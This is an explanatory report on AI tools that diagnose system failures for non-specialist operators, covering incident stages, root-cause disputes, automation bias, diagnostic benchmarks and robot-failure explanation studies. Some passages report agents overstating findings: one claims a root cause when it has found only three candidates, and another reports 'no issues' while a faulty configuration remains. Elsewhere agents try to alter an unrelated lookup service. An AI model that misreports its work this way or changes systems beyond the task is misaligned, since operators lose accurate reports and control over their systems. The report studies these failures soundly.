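# AI explanations of system failures for operators who are not specialists

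## Who receives AI failure explanations and what they must decide

An AI failure explanation is a text that an AI tool gives to a system's operator when the system breaks. It names a cause, called the diagnosis, gives evidence for it and usually advises an action. The operator is the person in charge of the system who has to respond, whatever their job title. An incident is any unplanned failure or slowdown that needs a response. The tools work from telemetry, which is the logs, measurements and request records that a system produces as it runs.

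The software company Atlassian has built such a tool, and CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, published a sample of the tool's output. In the sample, the share of failing requests at a payment service rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. The checkout service then slows down, with the slowest one percent of its requests taking at least 2,100 milliseconds, up from 340. After that, users get error pages. According to the sample, the fault probably began in the payment service, because the trouble started there and the other services depend on it. The text ends with a confidence of 0.87.

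Cloud monitoring tools now include AI explanations of failures. In IBM's *Enhancing Instana's Observability*, an engineer opens an incident, scrolls to a panel headed "Probable Root Cause" and clicks a button to start an AI investigation. Small teams are an obvious market. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, covered the December 2026 launch of NeuBird Incident Command, which puts an AI agent in charge of an incident and brings in people when it needs their judgment. NeuBird's president said in a broadcast interview at the launch event that platform teams have held steady or shrunk while their infrastructure multiplied, and that some customers were getting millions of alerts a day. These are a vendor's claims about its own market, and the article doesn't give a figure for how often the named cause is right. Vercel's *Investigation* describes a similar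 feature, which the web-hosting company sells on its mid-priced plan as well as to large enterprises. When an error alert fires, the tool investigates and returns a likely root cause, the impact and suggested next steps. Vercel's monitoring add-on includes ten of these investigations per billing cycle.

AI explanations of failures can also reach people outside cloud providers. A shop owner who had an AI system write the shop's software will ask an AI system why the software broke. A help-desk worker reads a suggested cause beside a customer's ticket. A shift operator in a plant control room sees a probable diagnosis along with a screen full of alarms. A household robot that stops in the middle of the kitchen displays a reason to its owner. An inspection robot sends a technician a reason from inside a pipe, where nobody can go and look.

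Many of these people are non-expert operators, meaning that they lack specialist knowledge of the part that failed. Even skilled engineers are non-experts when the broken part belongs to someone else. Hochstein (2026), an engineer who handles outages for a living, wrote in *Dear researchers* that nobody understands the whole of a modern software system, because separate teams own its pieces and incidents tend to cut across them. At Atlassian, according to CNCF, senior engineers with years of experience on the system can find a fault in minutes, while everyone else takes much longer. Sometimes the right person is unavailable. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, described a Saturday when its AI debugger began to fail and few of the team were on duty. The company's head of AI, who happened to be online, paged engineers and took the problem to an AI tool while he waited for them.

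### From alert to mitigation

An incident goes through detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, though real incidents also return to earlier stages. At each stage the operator can act, check something, wait or call someone.

Detection starts with an automatic alert or a complaint, and the operator has to decide whether something is wrong that needs a person's attention. Usually that means checking what users are getting, such as whether a customer can pay. But Hochstein pointed out that a healthy system always produces some errors, so an error that turns up during an outage may have nothing to do with it. Employees may also see a fault that customers do not, because companies often show new features to their own staff first. Waiting is reasonable when a problem may pass on its own, but it also leads people to miss real outages, especially after a run of false alarms. Google's *Monitoring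 Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, warns that engineers who get too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including real ones.

During triage, the operator decides how bad the incident is and who should handle it. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* contrasts a fault that affects one user in rare circumstances, which can wait for office hours, with a global outage, which justifies waking everybody. For a non-expert operator, the best move at this point is often to call someone, and an explanation can be useful just by showing whom to call. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. Within 14 minutes, an AI agent had written a brief that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a shortage of capacity. The on-call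 engineer, who belonged to the team that runs the service, read it and had to choose between escalating and dealing with the bug. An operator unfamiliar with the service would have had much less information for making the same choice.

Google's troubleshooting chapter describes diagnosis, the search for a cause, as a loop in which the engineer forms a hypothesis, then either checks it against the system's observed state or makes a controlled change and observes the result. An AI explanation tends to present a cause as though the loop is finished. The operator must decide whether to accept that answer or check it while the outage continues.

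Mitigation is "any action you might take to reduce the impact of a breakage" (Mace, 2020, *Generic mitigations*). Examples include moving traffic away from a faulty area and taking a broken device offline. *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues), which draws on discussions with a large cloud provider's network operators, calls mitigation the most important step because it ends the harm to customers. Providers try to mitigate within 30 minutes. An operator can also make things worse at this step, so the choice between acting and calling someone matters most here.

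### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Mitigation often doesn't have to wait for diagnosis, even though the stages are listed in that order. Google tells new engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause of a major outage straight away. They should first get the system working as well as it can, by sending traffic elsewhere, refusing some of it or switching off parts of the service, and should save the logs for later. The chapter compares this to how novice pilots learn to handle an emergency, by flying the airplane first and troubleshooting second.

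Engineers at the social network Bluesky ended an outage in April 2026 before they knew its cause. As Hochstein retells it, a new internal service was sending requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbers a computer uses to tell its connections apart. The resulting flood of error messages led to further problems, and eventually the operating system killed the service for lack of memory. With so much failing at once, the engineers could not see where the trouble had started. They restored the site by having the software pick a random local address for each connection, which made many more combinations of address and port available. Jim Calabro, the Bluesky engineer who wrote up the outage, called the fix "insane" but effective. The team later found the true cause and removed the fix.

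Some teams plan actions that responders can take before they fully understand the root cause. Mace (2019), an engineer at Google, calls these generic mitigations. She argues in an O'Reilly article that teams should measure the time to mitigate an incident rather than the time to fix it, because building broadly useful mitigations is far easier than speeding up diagnosis. The classic example is undoing the latest change. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverts whatever triggered the problem, and advises engineers to identify theirs before they do anything risky.

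A correct diagnosis matters more when the right action depends on the cause. In a failure of Amazon's network service in Tokyo, which Hamadanian and colleagues recount, operators removed the failed devices, but the same failure appeared on others. The trouble ended only when they worked out that a newly deployed protocol had a hidden defect and disabled the protocol. Operators can still end an outage by following an explanation that names the wrong cause, if it advises them to undo a recent change and that change was to blame. An explanation is much more dangerous when it names the wrong cause and recommends a drastic remedy specific to that cause.

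### Symptoms, causes and the dispute over "root cause"

A symptom is what people see going wrong, and it may be far from the underlying fault. Google's monitoring chapter distinguishes the symptom (what is broken) from the cause (why it is broken), and notes that one engineer's symptom can be another's cause. For example, slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer in charge of the database, but to the engineer in charge of the website they are the reason pages load slowly.

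In monitoring tools, a root cause is the originating fault or condition that a diagnosis names. Google defines it as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the same event will not happen again in the same way. A contributing cause is one of several conditions that together produced the failure.

People disagree about how these fit together, and a Google network failure in the paper by Hamadanian and colleagues shows why. Google ran two long-distance networks. During an upgrade, a brief inconsistency in the configuration of one network triggered a bug in the software that directs traffic. The software misclassified the inconsistency as a failure and moved all the traffic to the other network, which could not carry it and began to lose data. Either the inconsistency or the bug could be called the root cause, because the traffic would have stayed where it was if either had been absent.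 The second network's lack of spare capacity could also be called the root cause.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it is "fundamentally wrong" to name one root cause for an accident. He reasons that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault seldom gets through. A catastrophe takes several small failures at once, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. He attributes the habit of naming one cause to a social need to blame something specific. John Allspaw applied the argument to web operations in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a 2012 post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He quoted a sentence by Cook and three other safety researchers, Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, which says that accidents arise from conditions people usually associate with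 the pursuit of success. Allspaw added that engineers looking for a single cause tend to stop at the last place where a human touched something.

Some of Allspaw's readers disagreed. One brought up the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots held the nose up during a stall. Another said this was the root cause, since a pilot with enough height can recover from a stall by diving. Allspaw answered that the weather, the frozen sensors and the confusing instrument readings all belonged in the account, and that investigators needed to understand why the pilots climbed. Another reader of Kitchen Soap asked what the right approach was, if looking for a root cause was the wrong one.

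Cook was criticizing verdicts reached after an accident, but an operator in the middle of an incident still needs something to change. His argument also helps the operator. If every contributing cause is necessary, removing any one of them should prevent the failure, so the operator can look for the one that is quickest and safest to remove. This works less well once a failure sustains itself, as Bluesky's did, because removing the original cause may no longer stop it. Google's definition is compatible with both sides, since under it an incident can have several root causes, each of which should be repaired. The critics do show that naming a single cause in an explanation means choosing it from several, even when that cause is real.

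### Two ways to err with automated advice

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both in 120 medical students, using a simulated prescribing system with deliberately correct or incorrect alerts. Students made a commission error if they left out a safe medicine because of a false alert, and an omission error if they prescribed a dangerous one when no alert appeared. In an incident, an operator who restarts a healthy machine on bad automated advice makes a commission error, and one who ignores customers' complaints because the monitoring tool has raised no alert makes an omission error.

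Over-reliance is the broader term for accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which reviews experiments on AI advice, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well without meeting that standard. An operator can therefore follow good advice for months without learning to recognize bad advice during an incident.

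### What a non-specialist lacks

According to Google's troubleshooting chapter, good troubleshooting takes a general method and solid knowledge of the particular system, and little can substitute for that knowledge. A non-expert operator reading an AI explanation lacks it in several ways.

Operators who are not specialists may lack a model of how the system normally behaves. In Atlassian's sample, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. The text helps by supplying the baseline, but the operator must still judge whether a payment service that handles more than 99% of its requests could make the checkout six times slower. Someone who works with those services would have a view. Hochstein gives a harder case, in which a service responds slowly and returns the error codes of an overloaded machine while its processor use looks normal. The graph of processor use may show an average over many containers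 (the separate units in which the software runs) and hide one that is overloaded. A newcomer could easily take the normal average as proof that overload is impossible.

Knowing which check will tell two causes apart is a separate skill. Suppose an application cannot reach its database, and either the network has failed or the database is refusing connections. Google suggests trying to connect with the application's own credentials, which can rule out a refusal, and sending the database server a simple network signal, which may rule out a network failure. An ideal test would confirm one explanation and rule out the other. Even a good test can mislead if, for example, a firewall admits only the application's machine, because a signal sent from an engineer's laptop will then fail although the network is fine. An operator who doesn't know which check to run tends to look for more of the same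 evidence, such as further signs that the application is failing, which are equally likely under either cause.

The operator also needs to know roughly which actions are dangerous, because some risks are not obvious. Google warns that turning on detailed logging to investigate a slow system can slow it further, and then nobody can tell whether the fault is getting worse or the logging is causing the slowdown. Hamadanian and colleagues compare mitigations to medical treatments, which can harm the patient, and want any AI helper to assess the risk of what it proposes.

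An AI explanation could supply all of this, but it most reliably supplies a cause. In Hochstein's experience in mid-2026, that cause was one more signal among many, sometimes right and sometimes far off, with little in the output to show which. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, similarly found AI superhuman at reading logs but weaker at separating causation from correlation.

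### An invented example: the checkout at 14:05

In this invented example, an online shop's checkout fails at 14:05. At 14:02, a settings change reduced the checkout service's maximum number of open database connections from 100 to 10. Each request holds a connection until it finishes, so with ten connections, an eleventh simultaneous request has to wait. If each request takes a tenth of a second, 100 connections can handle 1,000 requests a second, but 10 can handle only 100. Requests queue, which makes the database look slow from the checkout service's side. The AI tool gives an overloaded database as the cause and advises a restart, although the database's processor is at 12%.

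The failing checkout and the apparently slow database are symptoms. The settings change is the root cause in the ordinary sense, and the number of shoppers is a contributing cause, since ten connections might have been enough at four in the morning. Restarting the database would be a commission error, because it would interrupt anything else that uses the database and leave the limit of ten in place. Restoring the limit to 100 is the mitigation that works, and an operator could find it without a diagnosis by asking what changed just before 14:05.

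Running out of database connections is a common fault. Lightrun, which sells an AI tool for incidents, uses a checkout service with this fault as a worked example in its documentation. The fix there is to allow more connections and restart the service, not the database.

The 12% processor use should make an operator hesitate, because an overloaded database usually keeps its processor busy. But a database can also be short of disk capacity, or stuck on operations that block one another, while its processor is nearly idle. A better check, which Google's monitoring chapter recommends for slow web pages, is to compare the database's speed as measured from the service that calls it with its speed by its own measurements. If the database is answering queries in its usual time while the checkout service waits, the delay lies somewhere between them and restarting the database will not remove it.

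## How an AI system gets from an alert to a named cause, and where it errs

An AI tool usually reaches a diagnosis in stages. Software first reduces the telemetry to a list of alerts. The tool combines these with a map of which parts of the system depend on which, and often with documents or reports of past incidents. A language model then uses this material, and in many tools the results of its own queries, to rank the possible causes. Finally, it writes an explanation for the operator. Mistakes can enter at every stage, and those in the alerts or the map are hard for the model to detect later.

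According to the benchmark paper *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues were the first to apply specially trained language models to diagnosing cloud incidents. In 2023 they trained versions of GPT-3 on Microsoft's incident reports to suggest causes and fixes for new incidents. RCACopilot, another early Microsoft system, ran a prepared data-collection routine for each type of incident and gave the model examples of similar past incidents. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues object that models working from incident reports get a limited and often summarized view of the system. Many newer tools let the model read the telemetry or alerts drawn from it.

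### From telemetry to alerts

A busy system produces far more telemetry than a language model can read. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that half an hour of data from OpenRCA, a public collection of recorded failures, comes to about 2 gigabytes. Software therefore has to filter the data first, and most filters look for unusual readings.

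Riddell and colleagues used a different filter for each kind of telemetry. For metrics, which are measurements over time such as processor use, they chose the three-sigma rule. The software calculates a metric's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how far readings usually stray from the mean. It raises an alert when a reading is more than three standard deviations above or below the mean. If a checkout service answers in 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15, any reading above 145 sets off an alert. The rule also produces false alarms. If readings follow a bell curve, about one in 370 falls outside these limits by chance, so a system with 1,000 metrics, each checked once a minute, would produce nearly three false alerts a minute.

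A program sorts log messages into templates, so that "connection to A failed" and "connection to B failed" count as the same message. It keeps errors and rare messages, and when a message repeats many times it keeps only the first copy. An algorithm called an isolation forest checks traces, the records of a request's path through the services. It examines the response time and status code of each call from one service to another, and repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual call is separated from the rest after only a few splits, and the software raises an alert for it.

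All three filters discard normal readings, and a normal reading can be the best evidence against a wrong diagnosis. In the invented checkout example, the lowered connection limit lets only 100 requests a second reach the database. If 150 arrive every second, the queue grows by 50 a second, and after ten seconds a new request waits five seconds for a connection. The checkout service's response time soon crosses its threshold, and its log fills with timeouts. If the tracing software starts timing a database call when the service asks for a connection, it counts the wait as part of the call, and the filter raises an alert about slow database calls.

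A slow database is already a suggested cause before the language model receives any data. The database's processor use is a normal 12%, so it produces no alert. The settings change does not appear either, because it is not telemetry, and the model can account for it only if the tool can also search a record of changes.

### Adding dependencies and documents

Failures spread from one component to others that depend on it, so the model needs information about the dependencies. Riddell and colleagues gave it a knowledge graph, a list of the services, data stores and machines with the relations between them, such as which service runs on which machine. They built the graph by hand from architecture documents and configuration files. In the checkout example, the graph would include a link from the checkout service to the database. A service that has slowed down is often waiting for something it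 depends on, so the link makes the database a plausible cause. The connection limit is a setting inside the checkout service and would probably not be in the graph.

Many tools also search manuals, source code and old incident reports for passages that resemble the current problem, and add them to the model's input. Adding more material does not always help. In *Between Promise and Pain*, Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 112 questions about a demonstration hotel-booking application. It answered 93% correctly when given the source code, 59% when given plain-language descriptions of the code, and 89% when given both. With the descriptions, it did worst on questions about how a request travels from service to service (19% correct, against 88% with the code), and much of diagnosis depends on knowing this.

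Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, gives Claude a file he wrote about how requests move through the company's servers. Claude can also search the company's curated record of large changes by time. Palcuie finds that Claude quickly lists changes that might have caused an incident, but he has to stop it from claiming to have found the root cause when it has found three possible ones. With a record that included settings changes, the checkout tool would have found the 14:02 change almost at once. Without one, the tool might find an old report of a day when the database really was overloaded, which would make the wrong answer look more convincing.

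### Investigating, ranking and writing

In the simplest design, the model gets all the material at once and answers in a single pass. Other systems use an agent, a language model that can call tools such as database queries and use the results to decide what to do next. One common pattern is ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Another is plan-and-execute, in which it first writes a plan for the investigation and then revises it as results come in.

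Such a loop can take an investigation well past the first anomaly. Palcuie described asking Claude about a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. Because that code had been running for weeks, Claude then looked at the failing requests, which all contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, part of a group of roughly 4,000 that somebody had created with the same email template. Claude concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie admitted that he would have filed a bug for another team and stopped there.

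Some tools fix part of the investigation in advance. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published agents of this sort with three simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model. The simple set-ups were more accurate on every model that ran both. One of the published agents picks from written procedures and never reads the logs if its procedure has no step for doing so, which can make it miss the cause. In one case, an online shop's inventory service was refusing connections from the shopping cart. The cart's log had 43 connection errors in the period before the incident and 609 during it, and a model that received this log in a single pass named the inventory service as the cause.

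When the investigation ends, the model ranks the possible causes. Riddell and colleagues asked for three hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault, the path by which the fault spread and a written justification. The model produces the order without a separate calculation of how probable each cause is.

In the checkout case, an agent might start from the alert about slow database calls, look for more slow calls and find plenty. Given slow calls, timeouts and a dependency that connects them, it could rank "database overloaded" first. The slow calls and the timeouts both come from the same queue, so they are only one piece of evidence. Checking the database's processor use would have cast doubt on that ranking, but an agent that already has a plausible explanation may not check.

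### Six open models and 48,000 simulated failures

Riddell and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from the other parts of a diagnostic tool, so they gave the models alerts already extracted from the telemetry, a dependency graph and a few simple lookup tools. No human operator took part. The faults came from two public datasets. GAIA supplied 152 from a system with 24 components, and OpenRCA supplied 148 from an online shop with 60. The 48,000 simulated failure scenarios are runs of these 300 faults with different models, workflows and forms of input, and took 228 days of computing time.

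The team tested six open models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Five ran in both agent workflows and the one-pass baseline. The sixth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, could not call tools, so it ran only in the baseline. The table gives the percentage of faults for which a model's first hypothesis was right about both the component and the type of fault.

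| Model | GAIA, one pass | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, plan-and-execute | OpenRCA, one pass | OpenRCA, ReAct | OpenRCA, plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 27 | 27 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 31 | 29 | 24 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 25 | 27 | 23 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 26 | – | – | 0.7 | – | – |
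| Command R+ (104B) | 21 | 19 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Random guess | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best result was 31% on GAIA and 3.5% on OpenRCA. Counting an answer as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right raised these to 36% and 9%. The agent workflows improved the results little, and planning caused most runs with the smallest models to fail. Under plan-and-execute, 87.3% of the runs with the smaller Qwen model and 77.3% of those with Llama 3.2 ended in execution errors, such as reaching the step limit.

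The team listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5, which was not one of the models being tested, look for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its annotations, with a reliability score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average run contained about five of the failures.

The list has three groups:

- General failures would be errors in any field. They include making up evidence, claiming a causal link that nothing supports, putting an effect before its cause and anchoring, which means settling on one hypothesis too early.
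- Procedural failures are breakdowns in running the investigation, such as repeating the same steps or keeping a belief after a query has contradicted it.
- Diagnostic failures show a poor grasp of the field. A model may misread a metric, pick its evidence arbitrarily or blame the component where the symptom appears.

Weak support for individual hypotheses was the most common problem, but other failures better predicted a wrong answer. Riddell and colleagues compared the share of correct answers in runs with and without each failure. Four failures stood out: anchoring, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to revise a belief. For each of them, the share of correct answers in runs with the failure was more than 15 percentage points lower than in runs without it, and less than 55% as large.

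Oddly, blaming the component that shows the symptom was correlated with more correct answers. The researchers attribute this to their scoring. They counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and models often added weak second and third hypotheses because the task required three. A run counted as correct could therefore also contain this error.

These are associations, and a hard case might cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that the reasoning matters. They studied 5,000 runs with newer models and traced the wrong diagnoses to evidence that the agents had omitted or misread, and to unsupported reasoning. When they added a component that checks for these failures, accuracy rose in every configuration they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

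Stronger models have done far better than the six open ones. Bi and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 90 recorded faults. Averaged over these models, the simple set-ups ranked the faulty component first in 65 to 77% of cases, and the best combination of set-up and model reached 87%. The nearest figures from Riddell and colleagues, for the component alone, are at best 36% on GAIA and 11% on OpenRCA. Part of the gap arises because Bi and colleagues removed flawed cases, including those whose telemetry held no sign of the fault. In *SREGym* (2026), where agents work on a running system, the rate of successful diagnosis ranged from 38.1 to 72.6%. The old accuracy figures are therefore unreliable for judging current tools. The list of failures is less outdated, since Lu and colleagues found similar ones in models from 2026.

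### Missing data and poor documents

A model cannot find a cause that left no trace in its data. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases from public datasets and excluded 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. No one screens the failures in an operator's system this way, so a model may be asked to explain some whose cause left no trace.

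Losing one kind of telemetry harms one part of the diagnosis more than the rest. Riddell and colleagues withheld each kind, one at a time, and found that without metrics, models were typically 7 to 15 percentage points worse at finding the faulty component. Without logs, they were worse at naming the type of fault, by up to 13 points. Without traces, they often did better, apparently because trace alerts were so numerous that they obscured rarer and more useful signals. *SREGym* also found that adding noise from irrelevant disturbances lowered the diagnosis rate of every pairing of agent and model.

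Summaries can help agents handle the volume of telemetry. When Cornacchia and colleagues gave agents tools that condensed it, one agent's accuracy on performance faults rose from 30% to 85%, while another's accuracy on configuration faults fell from 100% to 80%. There were only two faults of each kind, so the exact figures mean little, but a summary can leave out details needed to find the cause.

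Documents can be complete and still be wrong. A two-year-old troubleshooting guide may list restarting the database as the fix for a slow checkout, because the database was the weak point then. A hand-made dependency graph goes out of date as soon as a team moves a service. The hotel-booking experiment shows only that unclear documents can mislead a model. How often outdated ones do is unknown. Palcuie has found a related problem with postmortems, the reports that teams write after an incident. Claude's drafts are convincing, but it is bad at identifying the root cause, partly because it doesn't know the system's history. If nobody corrects these drafts, their errors enter the incident records used for later diagnoses.

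Accurate knowledge of how a particular system fails can greatly improve an AI's diagnoses. Gopal and Krishnan used an AI pipeline to extract rules from an online shop's earlier failures about which telemetry patterns go with which faults, then tested the rules on a separate installation of the same shop. GPT-5.2 got 35.9% of cases entirely right with these rules, up from 14.1% without them. With a control set of rules written only from the names of the faults and metrics, it got 19.2%. The extracted rules came from incidents whose true causes were known, so a small team has good reason to record the causes it has confirmed.

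### Correlation, and symptoms reported as causes

In his March 2026 talk, Palcuie gave an example of Claude mistaking correlation for causation in an outage that Anthropic has had many times. Claude's servers keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. If they lose the cache, they must process many prompts again. On the graph, requests roughly double when the errors start, and later both fall together. Claude sees the extra requests and diagnoses a shortage of capacity that more servers would solve. The extra requests are real, but the lost cache causes them, so engineers need to fix the cache.

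Palcuie said he had corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He could add the correction to its standing instructions so that it got this incident right, but he expected it to make the same kind of mistake in others. He also thought a new colleague would believe the capacity story immediately. This is one engineer's account from early 2026, and it gives no error rate. But it resembles the checkout example, because in both cases the tool identifies where the strain appears and recommends a remedy there.

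Timing is not a reliable way to separate causes from effects. Gopal and Krishnan's procedure included an instruction to prefer the anomaly that started first. When they deleted only that instruction, the model solved a net eight more cases, although they do not claim that the gain is statistically significant. The earliest anomaly may be unrelated to the failure, or the fault may have taken a while to show up in the component where it began.

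A model can also report a symptom as the cause because it stops looking too soon. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues examined 1,675 runs by five models, mostly from 2025, on the OpenRCA failures. In 39.9% of the runs, the agent took the first anomaly it found as the root cause and did not trace it further. In 71.2%, it misinterpreted the data. All five models ran inside the same agent framework, and Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to the framework. The later comparison by Bi and colleagues supports them, since the same framework was among the published agents that did worse than simple set-ups. The percentages should therefore not be read as rates for a tool built differently.

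An agent can reach the right service and still miss the cause. In a run that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent reached the faulty service after 37 steps but never looked at its metrics. It then rechecked the symptom and blamed the affected service. Cornacchia and colleagues saw an agent find that a service had no running copies, start one and report no issues. The faulty configuration file that had set the number of copies to zero was still in place and could cause the same outage at the next restart.

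Agents can diagnose a failure when there isn't one. In another test by Cornacchia and colleagues, a database started slightly later than the service that used it, leaving some connection errors in the log. The last line of the log showed that everything had started correctly. The agents still spent many steps testing connections, and in the worst cases tried to alter the system's address-lookup service, which was unrelated to the errors. These were models from 2024, but it is still useful for operators to know that old errors in a log can set off a search like this.

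### Why a wrong diagnosis reads well

The finished explanation may show none of this. For the checkout, it might state that the database is overloaded, that calls to it have slowed from 100 milliseconds to five seconds, and that requests are timing out. The agent could write the same sentences if the database really were overloaded. In the wrong version, the measurements are correct, but the agent named the wrong cause because it didn't look up everything it needed to.

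An AI system can also name the right cause partly by guessing. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested language models on 754 faults in two applications and recorded whether they had gathered the evidence needed to confirm their answers. GPT-5 named the correct cause without complete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. An operator who followed that advice would fix the problem and might well trust the tool more, with no way to know how incomplete the evidence was.

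A detailed explanation can also be wrong. Riddell and colleagues checked whether the path in each hypothesis, from the faulty component to the symptom, existed in the dependency graph. On the OpenRCA faults, Llama 3.3 in the ReAct workflow gave a real path in 54% of its first hypotheses. Only 4% of those hypotheses named the right component, and 0.3% named both the right component and the right type of fault. A non-expert operator who looked up the path on a system diagram would usually find it there and could take this as confirmation.

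Reading a model's reasoning helps less than it might seem, because the model can write an explanation without going back over how it reached its answer. In the study by Lu and colleagues, each agent received a final instruction, after its investigation, to name the cause and describe how the fault had spread. Nothing required the agent to have checked the links it listed. Kim and colleagues warned a model about common mistakes, such as accepting the first anomaly as the cause. The model acknowledged the warnings in its written reasoning but still made the same errors of interpretation.

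In tools with several agents, the model that writes the explanation may not have a record of what the others did. Kim and colleagues studied a framework in which one agent gives instructions and another turns them into code and reports back in a summary. For three of the five models, the code did not match the instruction in roughly a quarter of the steps. The first agent had no access to the code, so it could not detect the mismatch. A sentence such as "memory use was normal" could therefore rest on a measurement of something else. A stated confidence level does not solve the problem unless someone has compared it with how often the tool is right. The raw reading and the query behind it are better evidence, because another person can run the query again.

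## When explanations help people without specialist knowledge

A correct explanation can help a non-expert operator understand what failed, choose the right action, or feel more confident and less burdened. Many experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others. Researchers have tested explanations on security novices, IT administrators, beginning programmers, and people with no training in robotics. Most of these explanations were correct or nearly correct.

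### A household robot that cannot pick up the milk

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied what an explanation should contain when the reader knows nothing about robotics. They simulated a wheeled robot with one arm that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons: the object was missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot had lost track of its position or had a fault in its motor controller.

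The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. They dropped ten who made no mistakes even without an explanation, on the assumption that these were not novices. The remaining 70 were in five groups of 13 to 15, and each group got a different kind of explanation. For a hidden object, the explanations were, in shortened form:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
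| No explanation | – |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and context | It could not find the object because the object is hidden |
| Action and history | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object |
| Action, context and history | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object because the object is hidden |

Everyone first watched the robot succeed three times. They then saw six failures with no explanation and twelve more with the type of explanation assigned to their group. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and a solution. The researchers scored the answers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a person misses a right answer or picks a wrong one. They then measured how much the score rose between the two stages.

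The group that received both context and history scored highest at naming causes and choosing solutions. Das and colleagues show the average gains only in charts. The two groups with context improved more at naming the cause than the group with no explanation (p = 0.0012) and the two groups that got the action without context (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The context groups also improved more at choosing a solution than the group with no explanation (p = 0.007), but the paper reports no significant advantage over the groups without context.

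The evidence for history is weaker. The two groups with history improved more than the group with no explanation at naming causes (p = 0.003) and at choosing solutions (p = 0.006). But one of those two groups also received context, so the comparison doesn't show how much history adds by itself.

Context probably helps because each failed action in this task had two possible causes. If the robot could not find the milk, either the milk was missing and a person would have to fetch it, or it was hidden and a person would have to move whatever was in front of it. Naming the failed action cuts six possible causes to two, and context identifies which one occurred. History can rule out trouble in the earlier steps, since a robot that has finished scanning the table must have reached it. In the invented checkout example, the context would be that a settings change cut the number of database connections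 to ten. Useful history would be that the database was still answering queries in its usual time.

An explanation with context states the cause, so asking people to name the cause partly tests reading. Choosing a solution takes one more step. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) reports an earlier version of the experiment with 45 people, which measured the two separately. Explanations with and without context both helped people identify the failed action and increased their reported confidence. People who received context chose the right solution significantly more often than people who were told only the failed action. Those told only the failed action reported about as much difficulty working out a solution as people given no explanation.

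Das and colleagues wrote the explanations in these experiments by hand. For the 2021 paper, they also trained a small language model to write explanations with context and history from the robot's internal data. On office scenes not seen in training, ten trained versions of the model produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time on average. The researchers tested the best version's explanations on 41 people. Those who read them were as good at naming causes as those who read handwritten ones, and much better than those with no explanation. For solutions, the advantage over no explanation was significant with handwritten explanations (p = 0.038) and just short of significant with generated ones (p = 0.060). The difference between handwritten and generated explanations was negligible. This suggests that mostly correct explanations can be nearly as useful as perfect ones, though the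 researchers had picked the best version by its results on the same office scenes.

### More detail, and the right detail

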